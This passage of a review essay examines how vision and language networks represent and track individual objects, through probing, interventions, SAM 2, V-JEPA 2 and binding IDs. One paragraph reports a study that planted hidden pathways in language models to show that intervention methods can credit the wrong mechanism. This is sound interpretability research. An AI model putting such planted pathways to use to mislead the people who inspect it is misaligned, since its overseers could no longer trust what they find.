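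One common answer is that a state represents what it has the function of representing, a function it gets from a history of selection or successful use. Training can provide such a history, according to work that Beckmann and Queloz discuss, but here it does so only if mixing up the cars makes the predictions worse. If identical cars in the training clips never went on to behave differently, a network that confused them would have predicted the frames just as well. It would then be hard to say that the signal had the function of staying with one of them. The training clips, as well as the test clips, therefore need events like the flashing indicator and the side road.

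Sometimes the signal goes to the wrong car even though the network is working properly. For example, car A might brake behind the lorry, so that car B comes out exactly where A was expected. Philosophers disagree about whether this is misrepresentation, since the environment caused the error.

Some writers would leave out this third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's first two but argues that misrepresentation alone does not explain anything, so it should not help decide whether a system has representations at all. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the condition redundant for its own purposes. The condition matters for particular things, however, because if a jump to B could never count as a mistake, there would be little difference between saying that the signal stands for A and saying that it stands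 for whichever car it is on.

### How probes and interventions can mislead

Activations preserve much of the input, so a probe can easily find information that no later layer uses. A trace of which car flashed its indicator might remain in the video network's activations simply because no layer has removed it. Probes detect correlations in the activations rather than causal variables, which Sharkey and colleagues count among the field's open problems.

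Deleting what the probe reads can mislead in the opposite direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction does not test whether the network needs the information. The network may hold the same information elsewhere. One method therefore trains a linear probe, removes what it reads, and repeats this on what is left until linear probes fail. But Harding notes that the method's developers showed a non-linear probe could still recover the property afterwards. If the predicted turn survives the deletion, the network may not have used the signal, or it may have had a second copy.

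Interventions can also produce behaviour that the network would not otherwise show. When researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude said it *was* the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect the output, but no ordinary conversation would have put the model in that state.

Less extreme interventions can create unusual states too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose a network's normal states all lie within a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of one state with the second coordinate of another can produce a state as far as r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues found that three common intervention methods push activations outside their usual distribution. This is harmless if later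 layers ignore the difference. But it can also activate a *hidden pathway*, a route through the network that ordinary inputs do not use, and this may produce the very output the researcher hoped for.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Liu and Chen tested how easily this could fool researchers. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, which left the models' answers to the test prompts unchanged, and ran about 1.4 million interventions. They could switch the pathways off, so they knew which interventions depended on them. One common method searches automatically for a direction to swap. They tried it on a task where the model had to choose "he" or "she". For the types of pathway that pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the method's successes came mainly through the planted pathways. Two common measures of how far the altered activations lay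 from normal ones did worse than chance at identifying these cases on that task.

The same paper found much less cause for concern in unaltered models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task depended on unusual activity later in the network, but only when the search excluded the directions that the model normally used. The paper's checks are unreliable when each unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, so the low figures do not rule out hidden pathways. For the cars, it would be sensible to patch in values from real clips rather than amplify the signal, and to check that later layers behave as they do when the network follows B without intervention.

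### Showing that the network has no concept of cars

Even if the signal passes all these tests, the researcher cannot say that the network follows A *without a concept of cars*, because none of the tests checks for that concept. The usual evidence that it is absent is a failed probe for "car", which is weak evidence because the probe may have been applied to the wrong layer or had too few examples. The network may also have a reusable concept that does not match the researcher's word, such as one that covers both cars and vans.

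There may also be nothing to find in the activations at that moment. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes active beliefs from those a system has but is not currently using, and suggests that a network would encode the inactive ones in its weights. A concept of cars might likewise be inactive during one clip and active during another.

A more powerful probe can make a negative result more convincing. For one group of models in *Refit the Probe*, a linear probe recovered little information, and a probe with a hidden layer recovered no more. At one layer of the network, the linear probe scored 0.560 and the more powerful probe scored 0.525. The linear probe is therefore unlikely to have missed information just because it was linear. But this result concerns what can be read from the activations, whereas a concept is something the network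 can reuse. Showing that the network lacks the concept would take three other kinds of evidence.

1. **No transfer to new contexts.** The researcher looks for a state that distinguishes cars from other things on the road and checks whether it does so in a car park, at night or from above. The researcher can also train the network on a new task, such as counting cars. If it learns no faster than it does with an arbitrary group of objects, it has probably not brought a concept of cars to the task.

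2. **No free recombination.** The training clips might contain red lorries and grey cars but no red cars, and bicycles but no cars rolling backwards down a hill. A network that can combine "car" with "red" or "rolling backwards" should make reasonable predictions about these new cases. If it fails even though it handles the same colour and movement in other objects, that counts against a reusable concept.

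3. **No effect on outputs about the kind.** Although the network has no word for cars, its predicted frames can show that it expects cars to behave in certain ways, such as steering with their front wheels. The researcher alters the states that best distinguish cars from bicycles. If the predicted car still moves like a car, those states are not what the network uses to predict how cars behave.

As a positive control, all three tests should also be run on a network that has the concept, or on a concept that this network clearly has. If the recombination test also fails for "lorry" in a network that otherwise handles lorries well, the test is probably too insensitive to show anything about cars. Even with good controls, the conclusion should state which contexts and layers the researcher examined.

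Often the researcher only needs to show that following A does not depend on the information that distinguishes cars from other vehicles, whether or not the network has a concept of cars somewhere else. To test this, the researcher can remove that information and check that the signal still follows A through the overtaking and out from behind the lorry, and that the network still predicts the turn correctly.

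## Vision networks that pick out and follow individual objects

Researchers have tried parts of this programme on real vision networks. Many of the experiments use still images, in which a network can tell one car from another but never has to follow either over time.

### Which patches belong together

A *vision transformer* cuts an image into small square patches and computes a list of activations for each patch. Layer by layer, it updates each list with information from the other patches. Nothing in this design groups the patches into objects. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether such networks nevertheless encode that two patches belong to the same object. They took the activations x and y of two patches and trained a probe to score the pair:

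φ(x, y) = xᵀWᵀWy

The probe learns a matrix W that reduces each patch's activations to a much shorter vector, Wx or Wy. The score is the dot product of these two vectors, which is high when they point in the same direction.

A linear probe cannot tell whether two patches belong to the same object, because it scores each patch separately and adds the scores. Suppose patches of one car score a and patches of another score b. Two patches from the first car then get 2a, two from the second get 2b, and a mixed pair gets a + b. That is the average of the other two scores, so the mixed pair can never score lower than both. The quadratic probe does not have this problem, and its form resembles the comparison a transformer makes between patches to determine how much information passes from one to another.

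A network might pass this test just by representing kinds. If its activations encode "dog" for some patches and "chair" for others, comparing the kinds is enough to separate the dog from the chair. Li and colleagues therefore also trained object-class probes, which estimate the probability of each class for each patch and score a pair by how well the two estimates agree:

Σ p(c) q(c)

Here p(c) and q(c) are the probabilities that the first and second patch belong to class c. Such a probe should fail when a picture contains two cars. The quadratic probe did better than the class probes from the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onwards, so the activations seem to distinguish individual objects as well as classes.

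| Network | What it learned from | Best accuracy | Share of the baseline's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Matching different views of one image | 90.2% | 64% |
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 84.2% | 42% |
| MAE | Filling in missing patches | 82.9% | 38% |
| Label-trained transformer | Naming the main object in ImageNet pictures | 76.3% | 14% |

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be wrong 27.4% of the time. The probe on DINOv2-Large was wrong 9.8% of the time, which is 17.6 percentage points lower. The error rate of the probe on the label-trained network was 3.7 points below the same baseline.

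Neighbouring patches often belong to the same object, and the activations contain information about position. The baseline does not account for this shortcut. But the label-trained network also receives each patch's position, and its best score was only 76.3%, so nearness alone probably does not explain DINOv2's result.

Li and colleagues explain the weak result for label training by noting that ImageNet labels only the dominant object in each picture. A network can learn to output "car" without working out where one car ends and the next begins. Learning to label a kind of object therefore does not guarantee the ability to separate individuals of that kind, and DINOv2 and MAE acquired some of that ability without labels. CLIP learned from captions and came second, so these results do not show that training on words hinders the ability. The networks also differ in ways other than their use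 of labels.

The results also do not show that DINOv2 lacks a concept of a car. Li and colleagues gave it a picture of two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers, the probe grouped patches by individual object. Towards the output, it increasingly grouped all the red cars together. In a simpler picture with two identical cars and a boat, pairs of patches from different cars correctly scored near 0 before layer 12, but many scored near 1 by the final layer. The later layers thus seem to represent something like a kind of object and to lose the distinction between the identical cars.

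Li and colleagues also prove that if two patches look exactly alike, only the network's code for position can give them different activations. The signal in the middle layers must therefore ultimately rely on position to separate such patches. It fades at about the depth where position becomes harder to read from the activations.

To test whether the signal matters, they shuffled the part of the activations that the probe reads among the patches of each image. They then retrained simple classifiers to identify what kind of thing each patch showed and which individual object it belonged to. Accuracy fell from 44.1% to 39.2% for kinds and from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects. The drop for individual objects is proportionally larger (about 20% against 11%), as one would expect if the shuffled part mainly concerns individual objects. When they instead averaged that part across the patches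 of each object, accuracy for individual objects rose to 37.0%.

Because the classifiers were new, these figures show what information the activations contain, not whether DINOv2 uses it. Shuffling raised the network's own training loss from 0.618 to 0.675, which is more direct evidence that it does. Li and colleagues accept that this evidence is still indirect. Shuffling some other part of the activations might have raised the loss by a similar amount.

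All of this concerns grouping within one image. A signal that marks patches as belonging together does not track an object over time, and Li and colleagues leave video to future work.

### Position indices in vision-language models

A *vision-language model* passes the patch activations from a vision encoder to a language model, which can then answer questions about the picture. If the picture shows a red square and a blue circle, the model has to mark which colour goes with which shape. This is called *binding*, and language models also need it to keep track of who did what in a text.

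Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied binding in the openly available model Qwen2-VL-7B. They showed the model pictures of several coloured shapes, each with a caption that described all but one shape, and had it complete the caption. Just before the model described the remaining shape, activations in layers 19 and 20 mainly reflected that shape's position, while those in layers 23 to 27 mainly reflected its colour and form. The model apparently determines the shape's position first, then uses it to look up the features there.

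To test this, Assouel and colleagues showed the model pictures of four objects in a two-by-two grid and asked for the colour of one of them. In a transformer, each patch has a *key*, a list of numbers that later processing uses like an address to select which patches to take information from. They averaged the difference between the keys at two positions over many pictures. Because the objects varied, their colours and shapes averaged out, leaving the difference between the positions. Adding this difference to the keys of the object at one position and subtracting it from the keys of the object at the other swapped their addresses. When they did this in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the other object's colour, with success scores of 93% to 99% depending on the pair of positions. The swap was far less effective in earlier layers.

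Because the swapped code contains nothing about colour or shape, Assouel and colleagues compare it to Pylyshyn's visual indexes. But the code works less well when objects resemble each other. The model described the missing object correctly 99% of the time when nine objects all differed in colour and shape, but only 89% of the time when the nine were made from three colours and three shapes. With sixteen objects, greater overlap in features lowered accuracy from 79% to 59%.

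The position codes were also weaker in these pictures. When Assouel and colleagues replaced the model's state at layer 18 with an average state for the same position, taken from pictures with less overlap, accuracy rose to 94% and 70%. This recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so the weak codes caused a good part of the loss. It is still unclear why the codes get weaker. Even in the harder pictures, no two objects had the same combination of colour and shape.

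Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, found two sources of the position codes. They showed models three coloured squares in a row or column and asked questions such as what colour the square to the left of the green one was. They then replaced the activations of the left and right squares with activations from a second picture, chosen so that the colours stayed the same and only the information about position changed. Replacing the activations of only the patches that contained the squares did not reliably change the answer. Replacing those of the whole strip of the image around each square, including empty background, made Qwen2-VL-7B give the colour of the square on the other side. The vision encoder had evidently spread information about the squares' positions to patches that contained no part of any square.

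The second source is in the language model. Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's information about position but kept the colours. The accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 100% to 60% for squares, to 62% for other shapes and to 43% for pictures of everyday objects, where guessing gives 33%. Without the encoder's position information, exchanging only the squares' patches in layers 11 to 20 did switch the answer. The language model can therefore build its own position code, attached to the objects, when the encoder's is missing. One of the five models, Pixtral-12B, seemed to rely mainly on this second source.

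The encoder's code also affects answers about ordinary photographs. In Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model, strengthening the code by a fixed amount corrected 43% of the wrong answers to questions such as whether a dog was to the left or right of a newspaper. Strengthening random directions corrected 13%.

### Counting by pointing

A person can avoid mixing up the objects in a crowded picture by looking at them one at a time. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, investigated whether vision-language models can do something similar. They first confirmed the problem in Qwen2.5-VL. When it searched for a particular coloured letter among 49 others, it attended more to letters that shared the target's colour or shape than to those that shared neither.

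They then examined Molmo-7B, whose developers had trained it to write down the coordinates of each object before giving a count. As it wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention concentrated on the corresponding object, most clearly in layer 19, though nobody had directly trained the attention to do this. Replacing the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another shifted the coordinates towards the second object, again most strongly in layer 19.

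The model's next behavior shows what kind of record it stores. Here, A is an early object in its counting order and B is a later one.

- When the researchers gave it B's attention pattern at A's turn, it continued with the object after B and skipped everything in between.
- When they gave it A's pattern at B's turn, it went on to B and did not start again from A.
- When they exchanged the two patterns, it returned to A at B's turn and then continued from the farthest object it had already counted.

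Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that the model has an intrinsic order and keeps a record of what it has counted. But a record of only the farthest point reached would explain all three results. If the model recorded each object separately, it should go back for the ones it had skipped.

Pointing helps the model count. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL on pictures of up to ten objects and tested it on pictures of eleven to fifteen. The version that pointed first still counted well, while the accuracy of the version that answered directly fell to 0% for the larger counts. Models that described each object but wrote dots in place of coordinates did less well than those that wrote the coordinates first. Coordinates seem to help because they let the model attach the description to a place in the picture.

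### That one, or whatever is there?

Like visual indexes, the position codes carry no colour or shape, but an index should also stay with its object when the object moves. In a still picture, an index for "that square" and a code for "whatever is at the top left" pick out the same thing. The result of the swap in Qwen2-VL-7B fits the second reading at least as well, since the model's answer was the colour at the other position. The second reading is close to Austen Clark's feature placing.

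Cui and colleagues tested whether these models represent an object's place by fixed coordinates or by its order among other objects. They made two pictures with three squares in a row, one shifted left and one shifted right, so that the rightmost square in the first picture occupied the same spot as the leftmost square in the second. A probe trained on both pictures could distinguish these two squares, which would be impossible if the encoder represented only fixed coordinates, so the activations also encode the squares' order from left to right. But a probe trained on only one layout did badly on the other, which suggests that fixed coordinates are present too. Interventions on the encoder's activations produced some answers that followed the coordinates and some that followed the order, while interventions on the language model's own activations almost always produced answers that followed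 the order. If the squares move, a different square can become the leftmost one or the one at a given spot.

A code for place could still function as an index if the network updated it as the object moved and used the object's speed to estimate where it was while out of sight. Testing whether networks do this requires moving images.

### Trackers and their object pointers

Some networks are designed with a separate place for each individual object. In *slot attention*, a small, fixed number of slots compete for the patches of an image, and each slot ends up holding the features of roughly one object. In video, slot models can track an object by keeping it in the same slot from frame to frame. *iSEE* (2026) adapts one such model, SlotContrast, and aims to preserve its representations of hidden objects without human labels. Slots make it easy to find where the network stores an object, but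 researchers still need to check that the object stays in the same slot.

SAM 2, which Meta released in 2024, is closer to the network in the example of the grey cars. A user clicks on something in one frame of a video, and the model outlines it in the following frames. The model is *class-agnostic*, meaning that it doesn't output what kind of thing it is outlining, and it treats a car and a shadow the same way.

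Pistos and Papież (2026), in *Beyond the Encoder*, describe how SAM 2 carries the object forward. An image encoder turns the new frame into spatial features, and the model combines these with its memory of earlier frames. A decoder then produces an outline, together with an internal vector o for the chosen outline. A learned function f turns this vector into the *object pointer*,

z = f(o)

which is a list of 256 numbers. The model stores the pointer next to a spatial record of the frame and consults both when it processes later frames. In the version that *3AM* (2026) uses, the memory holds the frame with the user's click, up to six recent frames and up to 16 pointers. If the user clicks on several objects, each gets a memory of its own.

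SAM 2's pointer carries information about what the object is like, unlike Pylyshyn's bare index. Pistos and Papież trained SAM 2 to outline tumours in medical scans, treating the slices of a scan like the frames of a video. A linear classifier could extract information about the type of cancer from the pointers, although the outlining task did not involve cancer types. *SAM 2++* (2025), which extends the model, describes the pointer as supplying "high-level semantic information".

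The model also computes a new pointer for every frame. Successive pointers concern the same car because the model stores them in that car's memory and uses the memory to find the car again. The memory as a whole is thus closer to an object file than any single pointer is. Unlike a person's object file, it exists because a user clicked on the car and engineers gave each clicked object a separate store. SAM 2 is therefore evidence that a network can follow an object without classifying it, but hardly evidence that networks come to pick out individual objects by themselves.

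*SAM 2* (2024) reports that removing the model's access to the pointers made no difference on average across nine datasets the model had not trained on. But the pointers clearly improved results on two other tests, one of which, LVOSv2, consists of long videos. In ordinary clips, the model seems to rely largely on its spatial memory.

*A Distractor-Aware Memory for Visual Object Tracking with SAM2* (2024) explains that SAM 2 always keeps the first frame in memory, along with six recent frames, the oldest of which is replaced by each new one. At normal video speeds, six frames last about a quarter of a second. If SAM 2 were following one of two identical cars and both passed behind a lorry for longer than that, it would have no recent view of the car, only the first frame and some older pointers. The first frame shows what the car looks like, but the other car looks the same. Unless the pointers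 preserve something about where the car was heading, the model may well attach the outline to the wrong one.

Later versions of SAM 2 mostly change the memory. The distractor-aware version adds a mechanism for handling objects that the tracker could confuse with its target. *SAM2Long* (2024) gives the model a tree of memories for long videos, with no further training. Both changes address ways a single running memory can go wrong. If SAM 2 outlines the wrong car, for example, that car's features enter the memory too.

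### What remains of a hidden object

SAM 2 learned from outlines that people had drawn or approved. Other video models learn only by predicting missing parts of clips. If they still represented an object when it was hidden, that would be stronger evidence that a network can learn to track objects without labels showing where the objects are.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested V-JEPA 2. Its *encoder* turns the visible parts of a clip into activations, and its *predictor* estimates the activations the encoder would have produced for the missing parts. The researchers made clips in which a ball rolls across a textured background. From a certain frame on, they removed the strip containing the ball's path and had the predictor estimate the activations for it. They then compared this estimate with the encoder's activations for two complete clips, one in which the ball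 rolled on and one in which it vanished. They measured the proportion of 60 scenes in which the estimate was closer to the activations for the clip in which it rolled on.

In one version of V-JEPA 2, the estimate favoured the ball in 92% of scenes at first and in none of them 0.27 seconds later. Two other sizes of the model also lost the ball within 0.3 seconds. The models did somewhat better when the ball had stopped before it disappeared. The estimates then favoured it in 13% to 41% of scenes on average, depending on the model, compared with at most 7% of control clips that had never contained a ball. Copying the last visible activations would have scored 97% or more, so the predictor retained much less than it had just received.

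After an opaque box closed over the ball, a probe could still read the box's contents from the encoder's activations with 91% to 100% accuracy for the next 3.5 seconds. The encoder processes a whole clip at once, so its activations for the closed box can include information from earlier frames. But when Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output, it detected the ball in only 2% of scenes half a second after the box closed. Someone who probed only the encoder might have concluded that V-JEPA 2 keeps track of hidden objects.

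The predictor does not lose the ball completely. Its estimates still differed measurably from those for clips without a ball, although the difference was too small to change the result of the comparison. The result also depends on how much of the surroundings is visible. When the researchers also hid 90% of the rest of the clip, as in the model's original training, one of the three versions kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds. When more of the scene is visible, the predictor seems to fill the gap from the neighbouring background.

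After further training on ordinary video with regions hidden until the end of the clip, the predictor's estimates also retained the moving ball for 1.1 seconds. Xie and Alanwar added a third clip for comparison, in which the ball stopped where it was last seen. But at 0.8 seconds, 77% of the estimates were closest to this clip, and only 18% were closest to the one in which the ball kept rolling. The predictor had learned that hidden things stay put, so its estimate was tied to the place where the ball was last seen rather than to the ball.

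After 3,000 training steps on artificial scenes in which a ball enters a box, the predictor's score for whether the ball was still inside rose from 0.05 to 1.00. The same training raised its result on IntPhys, a benchmark of possible and impossible events, from 84.2% to 93.3%. Training without boxes also raised the benchmark result, but did not teach the predictor that the ball was in the box. A good result on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model represents hidden objects.

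Other types of model did not do much better. VideoMAE, which reconstructs missing pixels, retained almost nothing. Cosmos, which predicts the next piece of a video, kept information about a stationary hidden object for over two seconds but lost it when the object was inside a moving container. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests what models generate, using 300 questions and human ratings of 14 video generators. Such ratings can show that a toy failed to reappear, but if one does reappear, they cannot show whether the model kept a record of the original or drew a plausible new one.

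### How the results compare with the four marks

The table applies the four marks of tracking from the experiments on people and infants to the main results.

| Network | Telling apart two of a kind | Surviving a change of features | Surviving a change of place | Surviving occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2: same-object signal | Yes in the middle layers, in a few test pictures; mostly lost near the output | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
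| Qwen2-VL: position codes | Partly: worse when objects share features, and no identical twins | Not tested over time; the code omits colour and shape | Not tested; the code stands for a place | Not tested |
| Molmo: attention while counting | Partly: attends to objects of one kind one at a time | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| SAM 2: object memory | Uncertain; a later version adds protection against distractors | Recent frames update its record of appearance | Built to follow moving things | Uncertain once recent views have left the memory |
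| V-JEPA 2: predictor | Not tested | Not tested | Keeps a moving ball for less than 0.3 s in the main test | Fails for a moving ball; partly succeeds for a stationary one |

For V-JEPA 2, the first column matters even if a model passes the other tests. Xie and Alanwar's clips contain one ball, so a predictor could succeed by representing that *a* ball is behind the strip, without representing that it is the same one. A test with two identical balls could separate the two. One ball would flash, then both would enter the hidden region and cross paths there. The ball that had flashed would turn red when it came out. The two clips being compared would differ only in which ball turned red, so a predictor that tracked two balls but not which was which would perform at chance. As with the grey cars, the predictor would first need training on clips in which the flash has this consequence.

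## How language models keep apart the individuals in a text

If a text says that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, a language model asked which city Bob lives in should answer "Bangkok". The model may have learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the text connects Bob with Thailand, so the model's activations must somehow link Bob to Thailand and Alice to France. A record of which words occurred would not be enough, because the same words would occur if Alice and Bob swapped places.

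A *discourse referent* is an individual that a text introduces, such as Alice or Bob, whether or not it corresponds to anything real. A language model has to keep Alice apart from Bob, much as a video network has to keep apart two grey cars, except that Alice and Bob have names.

### A marker for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a language model attaches a marker to each pair, which they call a *binding ID*. "Alice" and "France" share one marker, and "Bob" and "Thailand" share another. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country that has Bob's marker. In the simplest version of the idea, the model adds the marker to what it computes for the word itself:

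Γ(e, k) = f(e) + b(k)

The activations at a word e in pair number k are Γ(e, k) = f(e) + b(k), where f(e) encodes who or what the word names and b(k) encodes only which pair it belongs to. If we number the pairs from 0, the activations at "Bob", who is in the second pair, are f(Bob) + b(1). If the passage had put Bob in the first pair, they would be f(Bob) + b(0). Countries follow the same formula, with their own versions of f and b.

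If the formula is right, a researcher should be able to exchange the markers and leave the words alone. Nobody can read b(0) or b(1) off the activations directly, but the difference between them is easier to get. If the same word occurs in the first pair of one passage and the second pair of another, f(e) cancels out:

Γ(e, 1) − Γ(e, 0) = b(1) − b(0)

Feng and Steinhardt used this to exchange the countries' markers in LLaMA-30b, an early open model from Meta.

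1. They ran the model on passages with varying names and countries, and subtracted the activations at the first country from those at the second. Over 500 samples the particular countries averaged out, which left an estimate of b(1) − b(0).
2. In a new passage, they added this difference to the activations at "France" and subtracted it from those at "Thailand". By the formula, "France" now had Bob's marker and "Thailand" had Alice's.
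3. They asked the model where each person lived and counted how often the answer agreed with the original passage.

| Markers exchanged | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Countries and names | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length, on both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

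An accuracy near zero means that the model consistently gave the other person's city. If the intervention had merely damaged the model, its answers would have been random, and about half would have been right. Exchanging the names' markers as well restored the original pairs and the correct answers.

Exchanging the markers also affects reasoning that builds on the pairs. In a harder task, the question included extra facts needed for the answer. For example, Elizabeth lives in the capital of France, and the question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan and asks which colour Elizabeth likes. A larger LLaMA model answered correctly 73% of the time for the first person and 79% for the second. Exchanging the countries' markers reduced these figures to 25% and 28%, but with both sets of markers exchanged they were 71% and 77%.

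Feng and Steinhardt found such markers in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but not in every task. When a model had to match each letter to its option in a multiple-choice question, it seemed to store the two together, without a separate marker.

### "The second one" or "that one"

The experiment shows that b(1) ties Bob to Thailand, but not what b(1) stands for. It might mean "the second one mentioned", which describes Bob by his place in the text, or it might be an index, which stands for one individual without describing it. The position codes in vision-language models raised the same question about squares in a picture.

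Feng and Steinhardt tested one possible description, "the one at this point in the text". LLaMA applies information about word position separately in every layer, so a researcher can make a word's activations appear to come from somewhere else in the text. When they gradually moved the two names past each other in this way, the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries slightly shifted the answers towards whichever country seemed to come later, regardless of which person the question was about.

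That rules out a marker for location but not a marker for order. The model computed the activations at "Bob" while Bob was second, so they could still encode that he came second, even after the move.

The order in which a text introduces individuals helps language models keep them apart. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, gave models passages about seven boxes and asked what a box contained. In one passage, Box Z held the coffee, Box M the stone and Box H the map. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the activations at the box's letter in the question varied along a direction that matched the order in which the passage had introduced the boxes. When they shifted the activation at "Z" one step along this direction, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone, and after two steps it answered the map. After three steps it answered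 the map again instead of the coat, which was in the fourth box, but after six it answered the meat, which was in the last. Dai and colleagues explain the repeated answer by saying that each place in the order covers a range of positions along the direction.

They also showed that this is different from counting words. Adding filler such as "I will find out that" before the passage moved every box further along in the text but barely changed where the boxes lay on the direction.

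Another of their tests comes closer to separating individuals from mentions. They repeated a fixed sentence about one box before the sentence of interest, so a box could appear in the third sentence and still be only the second box in the passage. The direction continued to separate the second box from the third even when both appeared at the same point in the text, so the count seems to go up with new boxes rather than new sentences. This result fits a marker that means "the second box introduced", or an index that the model assigns when a box first appears, but not a marker that means "the one in the third sentence". However, the repeated box kept the same letter, so the model may have used the label to identify it.

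Another result from Dai and colleagues favours the description. They rewrote the passages so that the objects were no longer in the boxes, as in "The coffee and Box Z are scattered around". The direction still reflected the order almost as strongly as before, although there was nothing left to bind. They conclude that the direction primarily encodes order and carries little information about whether two things are related.

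Changing the text cannot fully settle whether an index represents Bob or the second person the passage introduced. If a later sentence mentions Bob before Alice, a marker that tracks the most recent order of mention will no longer match an index for Bob. But Bob remains the second person introduced however the story continues, so any index for Bob will also fit that description.

An intervention can separate the two, because it can give Bob a marker he would not have had at any place in the order. In one experiment, Feng and Steinhardt removed the difference between the two pairs' markers, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added new vectors, made by combining differences between real markers in various proportions, some of them negative. Accuracy recovered when the vectors for the two pairs were far enough apart, but was only about 50% when they were close together.

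This favours an index, since a name and its country only needed matching vectors that differed from the other pair's. It is not conclusive, because the model might treat a vector beyond the first marker as "very early". Random vectors did not work as markers, so the model evidently reserves part of its activations for markers. Order may determine which of the available markers each pair gets.

### Three ways of finding Ann in a long list

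Two people are easy to keep apart by order. With twenty, order alone no longer works, as Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger found in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025). They constructed pairs of passages in which different ways of retrieving an answer would produce different words. A short example goes like this:

- First passage: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Second passage: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

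They copied the activations at the last word of the second question, just before the model would retrieve the answer, into the run on the first passage. If these activations contain nothing relevant, the model still answers "tea". Otherwise, its answer depends on what they contain.

| Mechanism | What the activations contain | Answer in the first passage |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | A place in the order, here the second | jam |
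| Lexical | The word the question asked about, "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A direct pointer to the answer, "pie" | pie |

All nine models tested, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters, mixed the three mechanisms. In lists of twenty, Gemma-2-2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last items. For items in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of its answers, and many of its other answers were items near the right place. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated for the weaker effect of position there.

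Which mechanism the model relied on more depended on the direction of the question. These models compute each word's activations only from that word and the ones before it, so in "Tim loves tea", the activations at "tea" can include information about "Tim", but not the reverse. To answer "What does Tim love?", the model can therefore search for the item that goes with Tim. To answer "Who loves tea?", it needs a pointer that leads back to "Tim".

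Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a simple formula for the score of each item i in the list:

Y(i) = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · [i = l] + w₃ · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the places that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ is greatest when p is in the middle of the list. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. The formula's predictions scored about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Always choosing the item at p scored 0.44, which is worse than giving every item the same probability (0.50).

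Of the three, the positional mechanism is the clearest case of a description. The lexical mechanism also works by description, using Ann's label, as in "whatever goes with Ann". A direct pointer sounds more like an index. To check that the copied activations contained a pointer rather than the answer itself, the researchers changed the second passage so that Ann loved cod, which did not occur in the first. When they repeated the copying step, the model no longer gave the item from the second passage. It did answer "cod" when they copied activations from one layer later, after retrieval. So the earlier activations contained something that leads to an answer only if the right word is in the first passage.

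But this pointer seems to lead to a word. In the example, it comes from a passage in which the pie is Ann's and second in the list, but it leads to a pie that is Pete's and third. An index for Ann's pie should not switch to Pete's. It is also unclear which pie the pointer would lead to if there were two, because none of these lists repeated an item.

Longer texts weaken the markers further. When the researchers spread the items through filler text 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, the positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first item, and the lexical mechanism also weakened.

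The number of pairs a model can keep apart also varies widely. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, a preprint from a small company, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave open models lists that assigned a task to each name, followed by distracting text. They measured the list length at which recall fell to halfway between its level for a single pair and chance. Across 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, this length ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the most the test allowed. Size does not explain all of the difference. Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters stayed between 3 and 6, while a newer Qwen model with 3 billion reached 24. Leading models are now much larger, so these figures are weak evidence about their limits.

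### When the boxes change their contents

In all these passages, Ann loves the same thing at the end as at the beginning. Tracking an individual also requires keeping up with changes. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied passages in which a rabbit is in Box R, a sock is in Box S and a toy is in Box T, and a later sentence swaps the contents of R and S. A model asked what Box R contains could have updated its record right after the swap, or it could have kept the original pairs, noted the swap and applied it only when the question came.

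The evidence favours the second possibility. Copying activations from a different passage at the full stop after the swap affected the answer for one box. Copying them at the colon after "Answer" had a stronger effect, and it affected the answers for every box. For Box R, the model appears to switch from R's marker to S's and then retrieve "sock" from the sentence where the word first appeared.

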